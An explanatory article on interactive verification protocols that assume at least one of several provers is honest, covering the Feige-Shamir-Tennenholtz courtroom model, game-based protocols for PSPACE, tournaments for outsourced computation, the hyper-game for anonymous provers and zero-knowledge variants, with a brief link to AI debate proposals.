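# Verification when at least one of several provers is honest

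## What it means to assume that one prover is honest

In theoretical computer science, a verifier with little computing power may ask several powerful provers a question that it can't answer alone. The one-honest-prover assumption is that at least one of them follows the protocol. The verifier doesn't know which one, and the others may do anything. Computer scientists have found protocols that give the verifier the right answer under this assumption, and have applied them to outsourced computing. Proposals to have AI systems debate in front of a human judge rely on a similar assumption.

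*The Noisy Oracle Problem* (Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz, 1990), presented at the CRYPTO conference in 1988, introduced the model with a courtroom example. Two lawyers who know a case in every detail give a judge conflicting accounts of it. The judge has little time and has to rely on what they offer. One lawyer wants the judge to get the facts right, because the true facts favor the client, and the other needs the judge to get them wrong. The judge does not know which lawyer is which and must decide anyway. The paper gives a precise answer to which facts a judge in that position can establish, but stating it requires a few terms.

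### The question, the verifier and a single prover

The question is always a yes-or-no problem, given by a rule f that assigns an answer to every input x. Complexity theorists measure a problem's difficulty by how the work grows with the input length n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. This is the usual criterion for a feasible computation, and the verifier has to meet it. The class PSPACE has much looser limits. It contains every yes-or-no problem that an algorithm can solve with memory polynomial in n, however long the algorithm runs.

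NP lies between the two. It is the class of problems whose *yes* answers have a short certificate that anyone can check in polynomial time. Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* illustrates it with a fable. King Arthur wants to seat 150 knights at the Round Table so that nobody sits next to an enemy, and he gives the task to Merlin, who is infinitely intelligent and whom Arthur never trusts. If a peaceful seating exists, Merlin writes it down and Arthur checks it in minutes. If none exists, Merlin sees this at once but has no short proof to show Arthur, who will not live long enough to go through every possible arrangement. Problems whose *no* answers have short certificates form the class coNP, and the seating problem appears not to be one of them.

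In the mid-1980s Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, and independently Babai, also let Arthur question Merlin back and forth and toss coins. The result is an interactive proof, which must meet two conditions. Completeness means that when the claim is true, some prover can convince the verifier with probability at least 2/3. Soundness means that when the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier with probability above 1/3. The exact numbers hardly matter, because the verifier can repeat the exchange and take the majority outcome, which makes the error shrink exponentially with the number of repetitions.

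### The guarantee with one honest prover

Now put several provers in front of the verifier. A protocol consists of a strategy for the verifier and a prescribed strategy for each prover. It computes f with error ε under the one-honest-prover assumption if the following holds:

*For every input x, for every choice of which prover is honest, and for every behaviour of all the other provers, the verifier outputs f(x) with probability at least 1 − ε.*

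The probability is over the coins of the parties. In the basic protocol of Feige and colleagues nobody needs coins, and ε is zero.

The "for every" clauses mean that the same protocol has to work whichever prover is honest, so the verifier cannot decide in advance which one to trust. The honest prover may also change from one input to the next. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, require only that for each fixed function and input one of two provers follows the protocol. Similarly, in court, the facts may support a defence lawyer's client in one trial and count against the client in the next. The dishonest provers can act on a common plan, and Feige and colleagues let them break cryptosystems, forge signatures and try out every possible consequence of a move in advance, so the verifier cannot rely on cryptography for protection.

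A prover is honest if it follows the strategy that the protocol prescribes, whatever its motive. Kol and Raz call such a prover truthful. A prover that gives the right answer but then defends it badly is not honest in this sense, and neither is a well-meaning prover that cannot carry out the computation. The assumption therefore covers ability as well as good conduct, and how much ability depends on the model. In the courtroom model the provers have unlimited computing power, whereas in the protocols of Kol and Raz the honest prover does an amount of work polynomial in the size of the circuit being evaluated.

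If all provers give the same answer, that answer is right because an honest prover gave it, and the verifier can stop. If two provers disagree, one of them is lying, and if they are the only two provers, the other is honest. Kol and Raz could therefore assume without loss of generality that one prover argues for yes and the other for no.

The guarantee also applies equally to yes and no answers. Suppose Arthur had asked two magicians for a seating, knowing that one of them was honest. If either gives him a peaceful seating, he checks it and the answer is yes. If neither does, the answer is no, because an honest magician would have produced one if it existed. A missing certificate therefore proves that the answer is no, which it would not do with a lone Merlin. This is the first protocol that Feige and colleagues gave, and it works for every problem in NP. They noted that, in general, the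 verifier in their model's protocols always ends with a yes or a no.

If every prover lies, the verifier has no protection. When two dishonest provers agree on a wrong answer, the exchange ends at the first step, with no sign of a problem in the record. If the probability that every prover lies is δ, the verifier's total error can be as high as ε + δ, and repeating the protocol reduces only ε. Adding provers lowers δ only to the extent that they fail independently, so ten copies of the same faulty program give no more protection than one.

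When the provers disagree, the verifier cannot work out the answer itself for the hardest problems in PSPACE. The known general methods take a number of steps exponential in n, and 2ⁿ already exceeds 10³⁰ at n = 100. A fast method for all of PSPACE would also solve every problem in NP fast. Hardly any complexity theorist expects this to be possible, but the conjecture that no such method exists for NP (P ≠ NP) is still unproven. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a post of 25 November about a run of AI proofs in complexity theory, Aaronson (2026) wrote that a proof of P ≠ NP now felt close. In outsourced computing, the verifier could often redo the work, but then it would have gained nothing by outsourcing it.

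### Four assumptions compared

The word "prover" makes it easy to confuse the one-honest-prover assumption with three closely related ones. For each, the table shows separately what protects the verifier from a wrong answer and what the verifier needs to get any answer at all.

| Setting | Needed to avoid a wrong answer | Needed to get an answer | If every prover lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One untrusted prover (interactive proof) | Nothing about the prover | The prover is honest | The verifier almost certainly rejects a false claim |
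| Several untrusted provers (multi-prover proof) | The provers cannot communicate | All provers are honest | The verifier almost certainly rejects a false claim |
| Honest majority | More than half are honest | The same | A wrong answer can win the vote |
| One honest prover | At least one is honest | The same | A wrong answer can pass unnoticed |

In a multi-prover proof, all the provers argue for the same claim, and the verifier questions them separately. It catches lies by asking one prover a question it has already asked another. Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-deterministic exponential time has two-prover interactive protocols*, required such a proof to hold up against any set of lying provers, with an error probability below 2⁻ⁿ. The verifier is therefore safe even if no prover is honest, provided the provers can't communicate with each other during the questioning.

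If most of the provers are honest, the verifier can ask all of them and take the majority answer, which is why Feige and colleagues set this case aside as uninteresting. Counting no longer works once half or more of the provers may lie. With four liars among five provers, for example, the vote can be four to one for the wrong answer, and the verifier must still accept the dissenter's answer. Unless the provers are unanimous, the verifier therefore can't judge an answer by how many of them support it and has to examine what they offer in its defence.

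The verifier in a single-prover interactive proof doesn't need to assume that the prover is honest, so someone who cares only about never accepting a falsehood should prefer that setting, where it is available, to one that assumes an honest prover among several. Someone who needs an answer has reason to prefer the second setting, because a single prover can refuse to answer or fail, and then the verifier learns nothing about x. In Kol and Raz's definition for one prover, the verifier ends, except with probability ε, with either the right value or a special symbol for "the prover cheated", and it is guaranteed to get the value only if the prover is honest. In their definition for two competing provers, one of them honest, the verifier ends with the right value with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the other prover does.

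### What the second prover added in 1988 and what it adds now

When Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz presented their model, a second prover seemed to make a large difference. Researchers already knew that single-prover proofs could not cover anything outside PSPACE, and most evidence suggested that they covered far less than PSPACE. Babai recalled thinking it plausible that they did not even cover coNP, so that Merlin might never be able to convince Arthur that a seating was impossible. Boppana, Håstad and Zachos had shown that a single prover with a fixed number of rounds could not cover coNP unless the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes built on top of NP, collapsed to one of its lowest levels. Fortnow and Sipser had then constructed an oracle, an imaginary source of instant answers for all parties, relative to which no number of rounds was enough.

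Feige and colleagues proved that a verifier with one honest prover among several can decide every problem in PSPACE without using randomness. The verifier makes provers who disagree play a game against each other. In the main variant of the model, it can decide no problems outside PSPACE.

The contrast with a single prover lasted little more than a year. Fortnow (2009), in *Breaking Walls*, describes first-hand how it ended. On 27 November 1989 Noam Nisan emailed a draft showing that several provers who cannot communicate can prove the value of the permanent, a function of matrices so hard to compute that the result covered all of coNP. Within a few weeks Fortnow, Carsten Lund and Howard Karloff found a way to do it with one prover, and they sent out a joint paper with Nisan on 13 December. On 26 December Adi Shamir, who had helped to draw the courtroom scene, announced that single-prover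 proofs reach all of PSPACE. The journal version is Shamir (1992), *IP = PSPACE*.

Feige and colleagues had written that the multi-prover model did not seem to make proofs more powerful, and had offered their own variant, with an honest prover, as one that did. On 17 January 1990, Babai, Fortnow and Lund sent out a proof that the multi-prover model can verify exactly the problems in NEXP, the class whose yes answers have certificates of exponential length that can be checked in exponential time. NEXP contains PSPACE, and Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, still described the view that the two differ as a belief. So by early 1990, the main variant of the honest-prover model matched a single prover in power and was probably weaker than the multi-prover model, in which the provers are questioned separately.

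An honest prover is still useful, partly because it lets the verifier work without randomness. If the verifier tosses no coins, a lone prover can predict every question and write down the whole conversation in advance. The verifier could then check that transcript like any other certificate, so such proofs exist only for problems in NP. Babai and colleagues observed that the same limit holds for several untrusted provers. If one of the provers is honest, however, a verifier that tosses no coins can decide every problem in PSPACE without error.

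Randomness also helps if the verifier can question two competing provers in private. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* states that such protocols can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE when each prover speaks only once, and exactly those in EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time, when the exchange may have polynomially many turns. Most complexity theorists believe that EXP is larger than PSPACE, and if they are right, no single-prover protocol can solve every problem in EXP. The one-turn result is just as striking, because a single prover limited to a fixed number of rounds is not enough even for all of coNP unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

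The last difference, and the one that interests people who outsource computation, is in how many rounds and how much communication the protocol needs. For a circuit of size s with d layers, the single-prover protocol that Kol and Raz started from takes about d rounds and d bits of communication, each multiplied by a power of log s. With two competing provers, they needed only one round for roughly the same number of bits. They also reduced the communication to a power of log s, removing the factor of d, by using a number of rounds that grows slightly slower than log d.

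## Settling a disagreement by making two provers play a game

When provers disagree, the verifier needs something from them that it can check. For a problem in NP, a certificate (also called a witness) is enough, as in Feige and colleagues' protocol with Arthur and his two magicians. The same protocol works with n provers. The verifier answers yes if at least one of them sends a valid witness and no otherwise.

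The verifier can accept a yes answer reached this way without trusting any prover, because a witness's validity doesn't depend on who sends it. A no answer is reliable only if at least one prover is honest. If a witness exists but three lying provers all withhold it, the verifier gets three empty replies, just as it would if there were no witness. For problems in coNP, the provers send a witness that the claim is false, so the yes answer is the one that depends on having an honest prover.

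The hardest problems in PSPACE don't seem to have short witnesses for either answer. For example, to show that the first player in a game can force a win, a complete strategy has to include a reply to everything the opponent might do. If the opponent makes 50 moves with two options each, that means 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) lines of play, which is too many for the verifier to read. The verifier could make the opponent's moves itself, but if only one line in 10¹⁵ refutes a false claim, it will almost never find that line. Feige and colleagues have the other prover make those moves instead, because it has an incentive to find the refutation if there is one.

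### The protocol for two provers

The game must have two players, White and Black, who take turns, with White moving first. It must have no draws and must end after a number of moves polynomial in the input length. In any such game exactly one player has a winning strategy, a fact that AIhub's *practical complexity of optimal play in games for two* (2022) uses for games on logical formulas. The proof works backwards from the final positions, each of which has a winner. One move earlier, the player to move can force a win if at least one legal move leads to a position won for that player, and otherwise the opponent can force a win. Repeating this step determines which player can force a win from every position, including the first.

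Some games of this kind are PSPACE-complete. This means that deciding who wins is itself a problem in PSPACE and that a polynomial-time procedure translates every other problem in PSPACE into a position of the game. The verifier can therefore do the translation alone, and its original question becomes whether White can force a win from a particular position. With two addressable provers, it then proceeds as follows:

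1. The verifier sends the starting position to both provers and asks who wins. If they agree, it accepts their answer and stops.
2. If they disagree, it sends the current position to the prover who named White and asks for a winning move.
3. If that prover sends no legal move, the verifier concludes that Black wins. Otherwise it makes the move on its own board.
4. It sends the new position to the prover who named Black and asks for a winning move. If none comes, it concludes that White wins.
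5. It makes Black's move and returns to step 2, until the game ends. It then accepts the claim of the prover whose side has won.

The verifier has to know the rules and which prover sent each move, but it never has to judge whether a move is good. The protocol as it stands doesn't work when answers arrive unlabelled.

The answer is always right. Suppose that White can force a win from the starting position, so the honest prover has named White. On White's turn, some move keeps the position won for White, and the honest prover plays it. On Black's turn, every legal move keeps the position won for White, because otherwise White could not have forced a win from it. The position therefore stays won for White until the game ends, whatever the liar does, and refusing to move only ends the game sooner. If Black can force a win, the same argument holds with the colours exchanged.

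Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, write the same requirement as a chain of quantifiers. Prover 0 argues that f(x) = 0 and sends the messages α₁, …, αₖ. Prover 1 argues that f(x) = 1 and replies with β₁, …, βₖ. The verifier's verdict V depends on the input and on the messages, and it must satisfy two conditions:

- If f(x) = 0, then ∃α₁ ∀β₁ … ∃αₖ ∀βₖ: V(x, α, β) = 0.
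- If f(x) = 1, then ∀α₁ ∃β₁ … ∀αₖ ∃βₖ: V(x, α, β) = 1.

Here ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for all". In both lines, ∃ comes before the honest prover's messages and ∀ before the liar's, so the honest prover has a good reply to anything the liar sends.

### A game with three moves

Chains of quantifiers also supply the standard PSPACE-complete game. Its positions are quantified Boolean formulas, in which every variable is either true (1) or false (0), for example:

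*There is x such that for all y there is z: (x or y) and (y differs from z).*

Going through the formula from left to right, White picks the value of each variable that follows "there is", and Black picks the value of each variable that follows "for all". White wins if the part after the colon is then true. The formula is true exactly when White has a winning strategy. This equivalence also appears in lecture notes from UMass Amherst.

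This formula is true. The prover who says so plays White and sets x = 1, which makes "x or y" true whatever happens next. The liar, playing Black, can choose either value for y, and the honest prover answers with the opposite value for z. The verifier puts the three values into the formula, finds it true and rejects the liar's claim. But a prover with the right answer could still lose to a liar by starting with x = 0, because Black could reply y = 0 and make "x or y" false whatever z is.

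If we replace "x or y" with "x and y", the formula becomes false, so the honest prover plays Black and the liar plays White. The liar's best try is x = 1. The honest prover answers y = 0, which makes "x and y" false, so the value of z no longer matters. Answering y = 1 would be a mistake, because the liar could then win with z = 0.

The verifier could have tried all eight combinations of three variables, but with 100 variables the full game tree has 2¹⁰⁰ leaves. The protocol takes only 100 moves and one evaluation of the formula at the end. The record of those moves is not a proof in the usual sense, because it contains a single line of play that two dishonest provers could have staged. Someone who reads it later can infer from the winner whether the formula is true only by assuming that one of the provers was honest.

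The provers can even do most of the final evaluation for the verifier. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this technique cross-examination. One prover writes down the value of every gate in the circuit that computes the verdict, and the other may point to one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The verifier checks only that gate. For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, about a million, it reads 20 bits to find the gate and three more to check it.

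### From two provers to many

Feige and colleagues extended the game protocol to n addressable provers by elimination. The verifier asks all of them who wins. If they don't all agree, it picks two with opposite answers and has them play. It discards the loser and repeats this until the remaining provers agree.

An honest prover never loses a game, because it always plays the side that can force a win. So the verifier never discards an honest prover, and the answer shared by the provers who remain at the end must be right. Each game removes one liar, so there are at most as many games as liars, and never more than n − 1.

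The verifier must discard the losing prover, not the losing prover's answer. Suppose Alice is honest and answers yes, Bob lies and answers no, and Carol answers yes but is secretly working with Bob. If the verifier picks Bob and Carol for the first game, Carol can lose on purpose. If the verifier then ruled out "yes", it would reach the wrong answer. Under the 1988 method, the verifier removes only Carol, and Alice beats Bob in the next game.

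In outsourced computing, the answer is usually a long output rather than a single bit, so each prover may give a different one. The game is a search for the first step at which two computations differ, and the question of who should play whom arises again. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum gave two methods, which *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) compares. In the first, all remaining provers play in every round, and each round eliminates at least one liar. In the second, every prover plays at once against every prover with a conflicting answer. If all n answers differ, this takes n(n − 1)/2 games, but no longer than a single game. The honest prover wins all of its games. Any prover with a wrong answer loses at least the game against the honest prover, so the verifier can accept the answer of any undefeated prover.

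A knockout tournament looks better than both. The provers play in pairs, the winners advance, and the honest prover has won after about log₂ n games. For 64 provers with 64 different answers, the largest numbers of games are:

| Method | In total | One after another | For an honest prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination one by one | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| All pairs at once | 2,016 | 1 | 63, simultaneously |
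| Knockout tournament | 63 | 6 | 6 |

Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, explain why the plain tournament fails once some provers give the same answer. The game needs a disagreement, so two provers who agree cannot play it. If the verifier merges them into a team and lets one play for both, the problem with Carol returns, because a liar can join the team with the right answer and lose the game on purpose. With a yes-or-no question, some provers must agree once there are three of them.

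Their repair is to make each prover commit at the start to the whole history of its computation, not just the result. The commitment is a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice fits only one history. The verifier can check every later statement against it, so nobody in a team can misrepresent the history the team committed to. This makes the tournament safe. Nehab and Teixeira tried it with one honest prover against 300 dishonest ones on a computation of about ten billion instructions, and the honest prover won in 128 minutes. The repair doesn't work in the courtroom model of 1988, because provers with unlimited computing power could find two histories with the same fingerprint.

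*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) proposes either repeated two-prover disputes or a tournament for outsourced machine learning. It counts provers with the same output as one, which is safe only if no member of such a group can lose on behalf of the others. If all k provers are dishonest, the verifier still exposes k − 1 of them but then accepts the last one's wrong output, so exposing many dishonest provers is no evidence that an honest one was present.

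The choice of method matters most when one attacker can pose as many provers. On a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly, an attacker can enter a dispute under thousands of names. Nehab and colleagues point out that eliminating provers one by one can then delay the result indefinitely, while playing all pairs at once can exhaust the honest prover's resources. Their protocol, Dave, divides the competing claims into small groups and plays all pairs within each group, so the honest side typically has one, three or seven games to play at a time. Because an honest player can lose only by running out of resources, they define "one honest player" as a unit of resources, not an individual. Under this definition, assuming that one prover is honest also means assuming that it has enough resources to finish the dispute.

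### What perfect play costs

In the 1988 game protocol, an honest prover has to play perfectly. Knowing which side wins isn't enough, as the bad opening x = 0 showed, and in a game of 100 moves a single mistake can let the liar win. Greater computing power helps a liar a great deal against a good but imperfect opponent, but not against a perfect one, because then there is no winning strategy to find.

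Computing perfect play can take extremely long with the known general methods. Lecture slides from the Technical University of Munich describe the basic method for quantified formulas. It sets the first variable to 0, works out whether the rest of the formula is true, does the same with 1 and combines the two results. The second attempt can reuse the memory from the first, so the memory needed grows only with the square of the formula's length. The time, however, can double with each variable. With 100 variables, checking all 2¹⁰⁰ assignments at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

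The provers in the 1988 model have unlimited computing power, which is more than the game requires. A prover with polynomial memory and exponential time could play it perfectly, but no real machine can run for that long. An honest prover that could be built in practice needs a different kind of protocol, such as that of Kol and Raz.

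## When the verifier cannot tell who sent which answer

In the two-prover game, the verifier asks the prover who named White for White's moves, and it knows which prover sent each reply. Feige and colleagues also studied two settings in which the verifier doesn't know this.

In the broadcast model, the verifier sends every question to all n provers and receives an unordered set of up to n answers, at least one of which is right. It can't question one prover alone, and it can't tell whether two answers from different rounds came from the same prover.

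The noisy-oracle model has a single, honest prover, but an adversary with unlimited computing power controls the line and can block or rewrite messages. If the adversary could interfere with every message, the prover would be useless, so the model assumes that some share of the messages arrives intact. The verifier receives one answer to each question and knows only that this answer is right with at least a certain probability, say 10%.

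The witness protocol for NP still works in the broadcast model, since it doesn't matter who sends a witness. Elimination doesn't work, because the verifier can't tell which prover sent a wrong answer. A liar can give a right answer in one round and a wrong one in the next, and the verifier can't link the two answers to the same prover.

### Why the simple game breaks down with three provers

If there are only two provers, a small change makes the game work without labels. The verifier shows both provers the current position and asks each to send a winning move if the side to move can win, and to send nothing otherwise. An honest prover follows this instruction, so if both provers send a move, the side to move can win, and if neither does, the other side can. If exactly one move arrives, the verifier plays it and asks again from the new position. When the side to move can win, that move came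 from the honest prover and is a winning one. When it can't, the move came from the dishonest prover, but the other side can win whatever move is played.

With three provers, two different moves can arrive at once. For the true formula from the last section, *there is x such that for all y there is z: (x or y) and (y differs from z)*, the honest prover opens with x = 1. One liar agrees that White can win but proposes x = 0, which loses to y = 0, and the other liar sends nothing. The verifier cannot tell which of the two moves is good, so if it drops one, it may drop the honest prover's.

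The verifier could follow both moves, but it would then have two games to track, and each could split again. If three provers propose different moves in every position, a game of 20 moves has 3²⁰ lines of play, about 3.5 billion.

### The hyper-game

Feige and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that the verifier can still decide every problem in PSPACE in the broadcast model, even if all provers but one are liars, as long as the number of provers n is polynomial in the input length. The proof replaces the game with a larger one, the hyper-game, in which the provers play many copies at once and the verifier discards most of the copies in each round. The underlying game also needs the rule that a player who has to move but has no legal move loses.

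A hyper-position is a matrix with at most n rows and n columns. Every entry is a position of the underlying game, and the same player is to move in all of them. To make a hyper-move, a prover does the following:

1. It chooses one column of the matrix.
2. It turns the column into a row, so that the top entry becomes the leftmost one.
3. It makes a legal move in every position of that row.

The verifier starts with a matrix whose only entry is the starting position. In each round it sends the current matrix to all the provers, collects at most one hyper-move from each, and discards any illegal ones. It then stacks the rest as the rows of the next matrix. A column with three entries becomes a row with three entries, so the new matrix has as many columns as the old one had rows.

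The hyper-game can end in two ways. In an *agreement*, all n provers make a hyper-move in the same round, and the verifier concludes that the player to move wins the underlying game. In a *resignation*, nobody makes a hyper-move, and the verifier concludes that the other player wins.

A *dominating column* is one where the player to move can win from every position. If the matrix has a dominating column, the honest prover chooses it and plays a winning move in each of its positions. Otherwise the prover sends no hyper-move. A *dominating row* is one where the player who has just moved can win from every position. A matrix can't have both, because they would cross at a position from which both players could win.

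The proof shows that the two kinds of domination alternate:

- **If the matrix has a dominating column, the next one has a dominating row.** The honest prover has made a winning move in every position of the column, and its hyper-move becomes a row of the next matrix. In that row, the player who has just moved can win everywhere. It doesn't matter what the liars put in the other rows.
- **If the matrix has a dominating row, the next one has a dominating column.** Suppose it is row j. Whichever column a liar chooses, that column contains exactly one entry of row j, and the liar has to move there too. The player to move is lost in that position, so the move leads to a position that the opponent can win. The result always lands in place j of the new row. When the verifier stacks the new rows, column j therefore consists entirely of positions that the player now to move can win.

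The honest prover can discard the liars' bad moves without the verifier having to recognise them. A liar who wants to keep playing must answer the honest prover's row along with all the others. Those answers collect in a single column. The honest prover continues from that column and ignores the rest.

The one-entry matrix has a dominating column if the player to move can win and a dominating row if not. By the two lemmas, every later matrix has one or the other, and the player who can win in that row or column is always the one who can win from the starting position. An agreement includes the honest prover, who moves only when there is a dominating column, so the player to move wins. In a resignation the honest prover has stayed silent, so there is a dominating row and the other player wins. One of the two must eventually happen, because each round adds a move to every position and nobody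 has a legal move once the underlying game reaches its maximum length.

### One honest prover against two liars

In an example with the same formula and three provers, Alice is honest, and Bob and Carol lie. To fit the rule about legal moves, suppose that after z has a value, Black has one last move if the part after the colon is false and no move if it is true.

White moves first and can win. Alice sends x = 1 and Bob sends x = 0. Carol has to stay silent, because a third hyper-move would end the game by agreement with the right result. Without knowing who sent which move, the verifier stacks the two moves into a matrix with two rows and one column. The row with x = 1 is a dominating row, since White has just moved there and can win.

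It is now Black's turn, and Alice sends nothing. Bob and Carol would like to play only in the position with x = 0, where Black can win. But the matrix has only one column, and it contains both positions, so each of them must also choose a value for y where x = 1. Bob chooses y = 0 in both positions and Carol chooses y = 1 in both. The new matrix is:

| | Positions that come from x = 1 | Positions that come from x = 0 |
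|---|---|---|
| Bob's hyper-move | x = 1, y = 0 | x = 0, y = 0 |
| Carol's hyper-move | x = 1, y = 1 | x = 0, y = 1 |

The verifier sees the four positions but not who sent them. White is to move and can win from both positions in the left column by giving z the opposite value to y, so the left column is dominating. In the right column, White cannot win from the upper position, where neither x nor y is true.

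Alice chooses the left column and plays z = 1 in its upper position and z = 0 in its lower one. Both results make the formula's last part true. Bob chooses the right column and plays to make both results false, and Carol again stays silent. The next matrix has Alice's row of two true results and Bob's row of two false ones. Black is to move, and a hyper-move requires a legal move in every entry of a column. Each column contains one of Alice's results, where Black has no move, so nobody can make a hyper-move and the game ends by resignation. The verifier concludes that White wins and the formula is true.

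The verifier never held more than four positions at once in this example, and with three provers it never needs to hold more. If all n provers make a hyper-move, the game is over, so any matrix they go on to play has at most n − 1 rows and n − 1 columns. With two provers that is a single position, and the hyper-game becomes the simple game with unlabelled moves. The verifier doesn't need to toss coins, and with 100 provers and 100 moves it handles at most 9,801 positions at a time and fewer than a million in all.

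The honest prover has more to do than before because it must judge every position in the matrix and then play perfectly in up to n − 1 of them. One bad move can destroy the domination that the proof depends on.

The limit of one hyper-move per prover is also essential. If liars could answer twice, they could send n hyper-moves while the honest prover stayed silent, and the verifier would mistake this for agreement. The verifier would still get the right answer if it dropped the agreement rule and always played on until a resignation, but too many messages could then make the matrix too large to handle.

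Labels don't seem to let a verifier without coins decide more problems. Hirahara (2015), in *Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many*, studied a labelled version in which each oracle is a fixed table of answers and at least one table is entirely correct. The verifier can again eliminate liars one by one, even among polynomially many oracles. Hirahara showed that a verifier without coins can solve the hardest problems in PSPACE this way, and none outside PSPACE. With the hyper-game, a verifier can decide the same class of problems without knowing which prover sent each answer.

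### Asking again over a noisy line

A verifier can use a single noisy line to simulate a group of anonymous provers by asking the same question many times and treating each answer as if it came from a different prover. At least one answer in every round must then be right.

Suppose that each answer is right with probability at least 1/p, whatever happened to the earlier ones, and let n now be the length of the input. If the verifier asks n·p times, the probability that every answer is wrong is at most

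(1 − 1/p)ⁿᵖ ≤ e⁻ⁿ,

because 1 − u is never larger than e⁻ᵘ. The failure probabilities of separate rounds add up at worst, so over R rounds the total is at most R·e⁻ⁿ. The number of rounds is only polynomial in n, while e⁻ⁿ shrinks exponentially, so the total soon becomes negligible. This is how Feige and colleagues extended Theorem 1 to the noisy-oracle model.

If an answer is right with probability 0.1, for example, the probability that 200 repetitions all fail is 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 in 10 billion. For a game of 100 rounds, the verifier asks 20,000 questions, and the probability that at least one round has no right answer is at most about 7 in 100 million. The matrix can now have 199 rows and 199 columns, or 39,601 positions, which is large for such a short game, but a computer can easily handle it.

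The condition has to hold in every round, not just on average. An adversary who corrupts all 200 answers in one round out of 100 has interfered with only 1% of the messages. But without the honest hyper-move in that round, the matrix may lose its dominating row or column, and the liar can win from there. If the honest answer in that round was silence, the adversary can replace all 200 silences with moves and fake an agreement. The repetitions therefore protect against random losses and against an adversary who leaves every answer some independent chance of getting through, but not against one who can concentrate its interference in one round.

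### Letting the verifier learn only the answer

The honest prover reveals the witness in the NP protocol and winning moves in the hyper-game. Feige and colleagues returned to their courtroom example to show why this can be a problem. The defendant has a perfect alibi for the night of the murder because he spent it with the judge's wife. His lawyer wants to convince the judge that the defendant is innocent of murder without saying where he was.

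Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff had defined a proof as zero-knowledge if the verifier could have produced everything it sees, in polynomial time and without the prover. To show this, one constructs a simulator, an algorithm that generates conversations no efficient test can distinguish from real ones. If a verifier could extract something useful from the real conversation, it could extract the same thing from the simulated one, so it gains nothing by talking to the prover.

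Because some provers may lie, a dishonest verifier can pretend that it received conflicting answers and ask the honest prover to refute them, hoping to learn something extra from the refutation. The definition for the one-honest-prover model therefore lets the dishonest verifier also control everything the lying provers send. The simulator is given the right answer to the original question, since the verifier is supposed to learn it, and must imitate the rest of the conversation whether that answer is yes or no. The NP protocol fails this test only when the answer is yes, because a polynomial-time simulator would then have to find a witness. When the answer is no, no witness exists, so the honest prover sends nothing and there is nothing to imitate.

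In this definition, the verifier and the liars it controls are limited to polynomial time, even though liars elsewhere in the model have unlimited computing power. Without the limit, a liar could work out the secret and tell the verifier, however careful the honest prover was.

### Blum's proof with locked boxes

A zero-knowledge protocol in this model builds on a proof that Blum (1987) devised for a single prover in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*. The proof is about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. A Hamiltonian cycle is a closed tour along the lines that visits every point exactly once. Deciding whether a graph has one is among the hardest problems in NP, so a verifier can translate any other NP question into it.

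The prover knows such a cycle and wants to prove it without revealing the route. In each round, it shuffles the points and puts their names into locked boxes, one for each point. For every pair of these boxes it adds another locked box, containing a 1 if a line joins the two points and a 0 if not. A graph with 10 points takes 55 boxes. The verifier then tosses a coin and makes one of two requests:

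- The prover opens all the boxes, and the verifier checks that they describe the right graph.
- The prover opens only the pair boxes along the cycle, and the verifier checks that they all contain a 1. The names stay locked, so the verifier sees that there is a cycle but not which points it passes through in which order.

If the graph has no Hamiltonian cycle, the prover can prepare for either request but not for both. It passes one round with probability at most 1/2 and k rounds with probability at most 1/2ᵏ. An earlier zero-knowledge proof by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, needed about k rounds per line in the graph to give the same confidence. For a graph with 100 lines and k = 20, that is about 2,000 rounds, compared with Blum's 20.

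Blum's simulator guesses the coin toss in advance. Depending on the guess, it locks either the real graph or an arbitrary cycle in boxes, then runs the verifier's algorithm to get a request. The boxes hide their contents, so the guess is right half the time. When it is wrong, the simulator resets the algorithm to the start of the round and tries again, so a round takes two attempts on average.

In practice, the prover uses encryption instead of boxes. This part still works even if the liars can break any encryption, as long as each encrypted message can be opened in only one way. The encryption is there to hide the cycle from the verifier, and reading other provers' messages doesn't help a liar find a cycle that doesn't exist.

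### Serial, parallel and mixed repetition

Suppose n anonymous provers use Blum's proof, and the verifier goes on to the next round whenever at least one of them has passed. If the graph has a cycle, the honest prover passes every time. If it has none, the honest prover says so, and each liar passes a round with probability 1/2. But the verifier can't tell whether one prover has passed every round, in which case it should accept, or whether different liars passed different rounds by luck.

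With 20 liars, the probability that none of them passes a given round is about one in a million. The probability that at least one liar passes in each of 100 rounds is therefore above 99.99%, so the verifier almost certainly accepts a false claim. More rounds don't help, because in each one some liar is almost certain to get lucky. If the verifier could tell the provers apart, it would require the same one to pass all 100 rounds, and the liars' chance of success would be below 1 in 10²⁸.

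Parallel repetition runs all n rounds at once. Each prover sends n locked graphs in a single message, the verifier makes all n requests together, and an answer counts only if the prover satisfies every request. A liar now passes with probability 1/2ⁿ, so it no longer matters that the answers are unlabelled. But the simulator has to guess n coin tosses at once, which takes about 2ⁿ attempts.

Blum had noticed this difficulty with a single prover, and wrote that he didn't know how to prove the parallel version zero-knowledge. Holmgren, Lombardi and Rothblum (2021) report in *Fiat-Shamir via List-Recoverable Codes* that Canetti and colleagues and Peikert and Shiehian settled the question in 2019. They showed that, with suitable encryption, some classical protocols, including Blum's, stop being zero-knowledge when run in parallel. This assumes that a problem called learning with errors is hard,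 which is a standard assumption in cryptography. Holmgren and colleagues then proved the same for the older protocol of Goldreich and colleagues.

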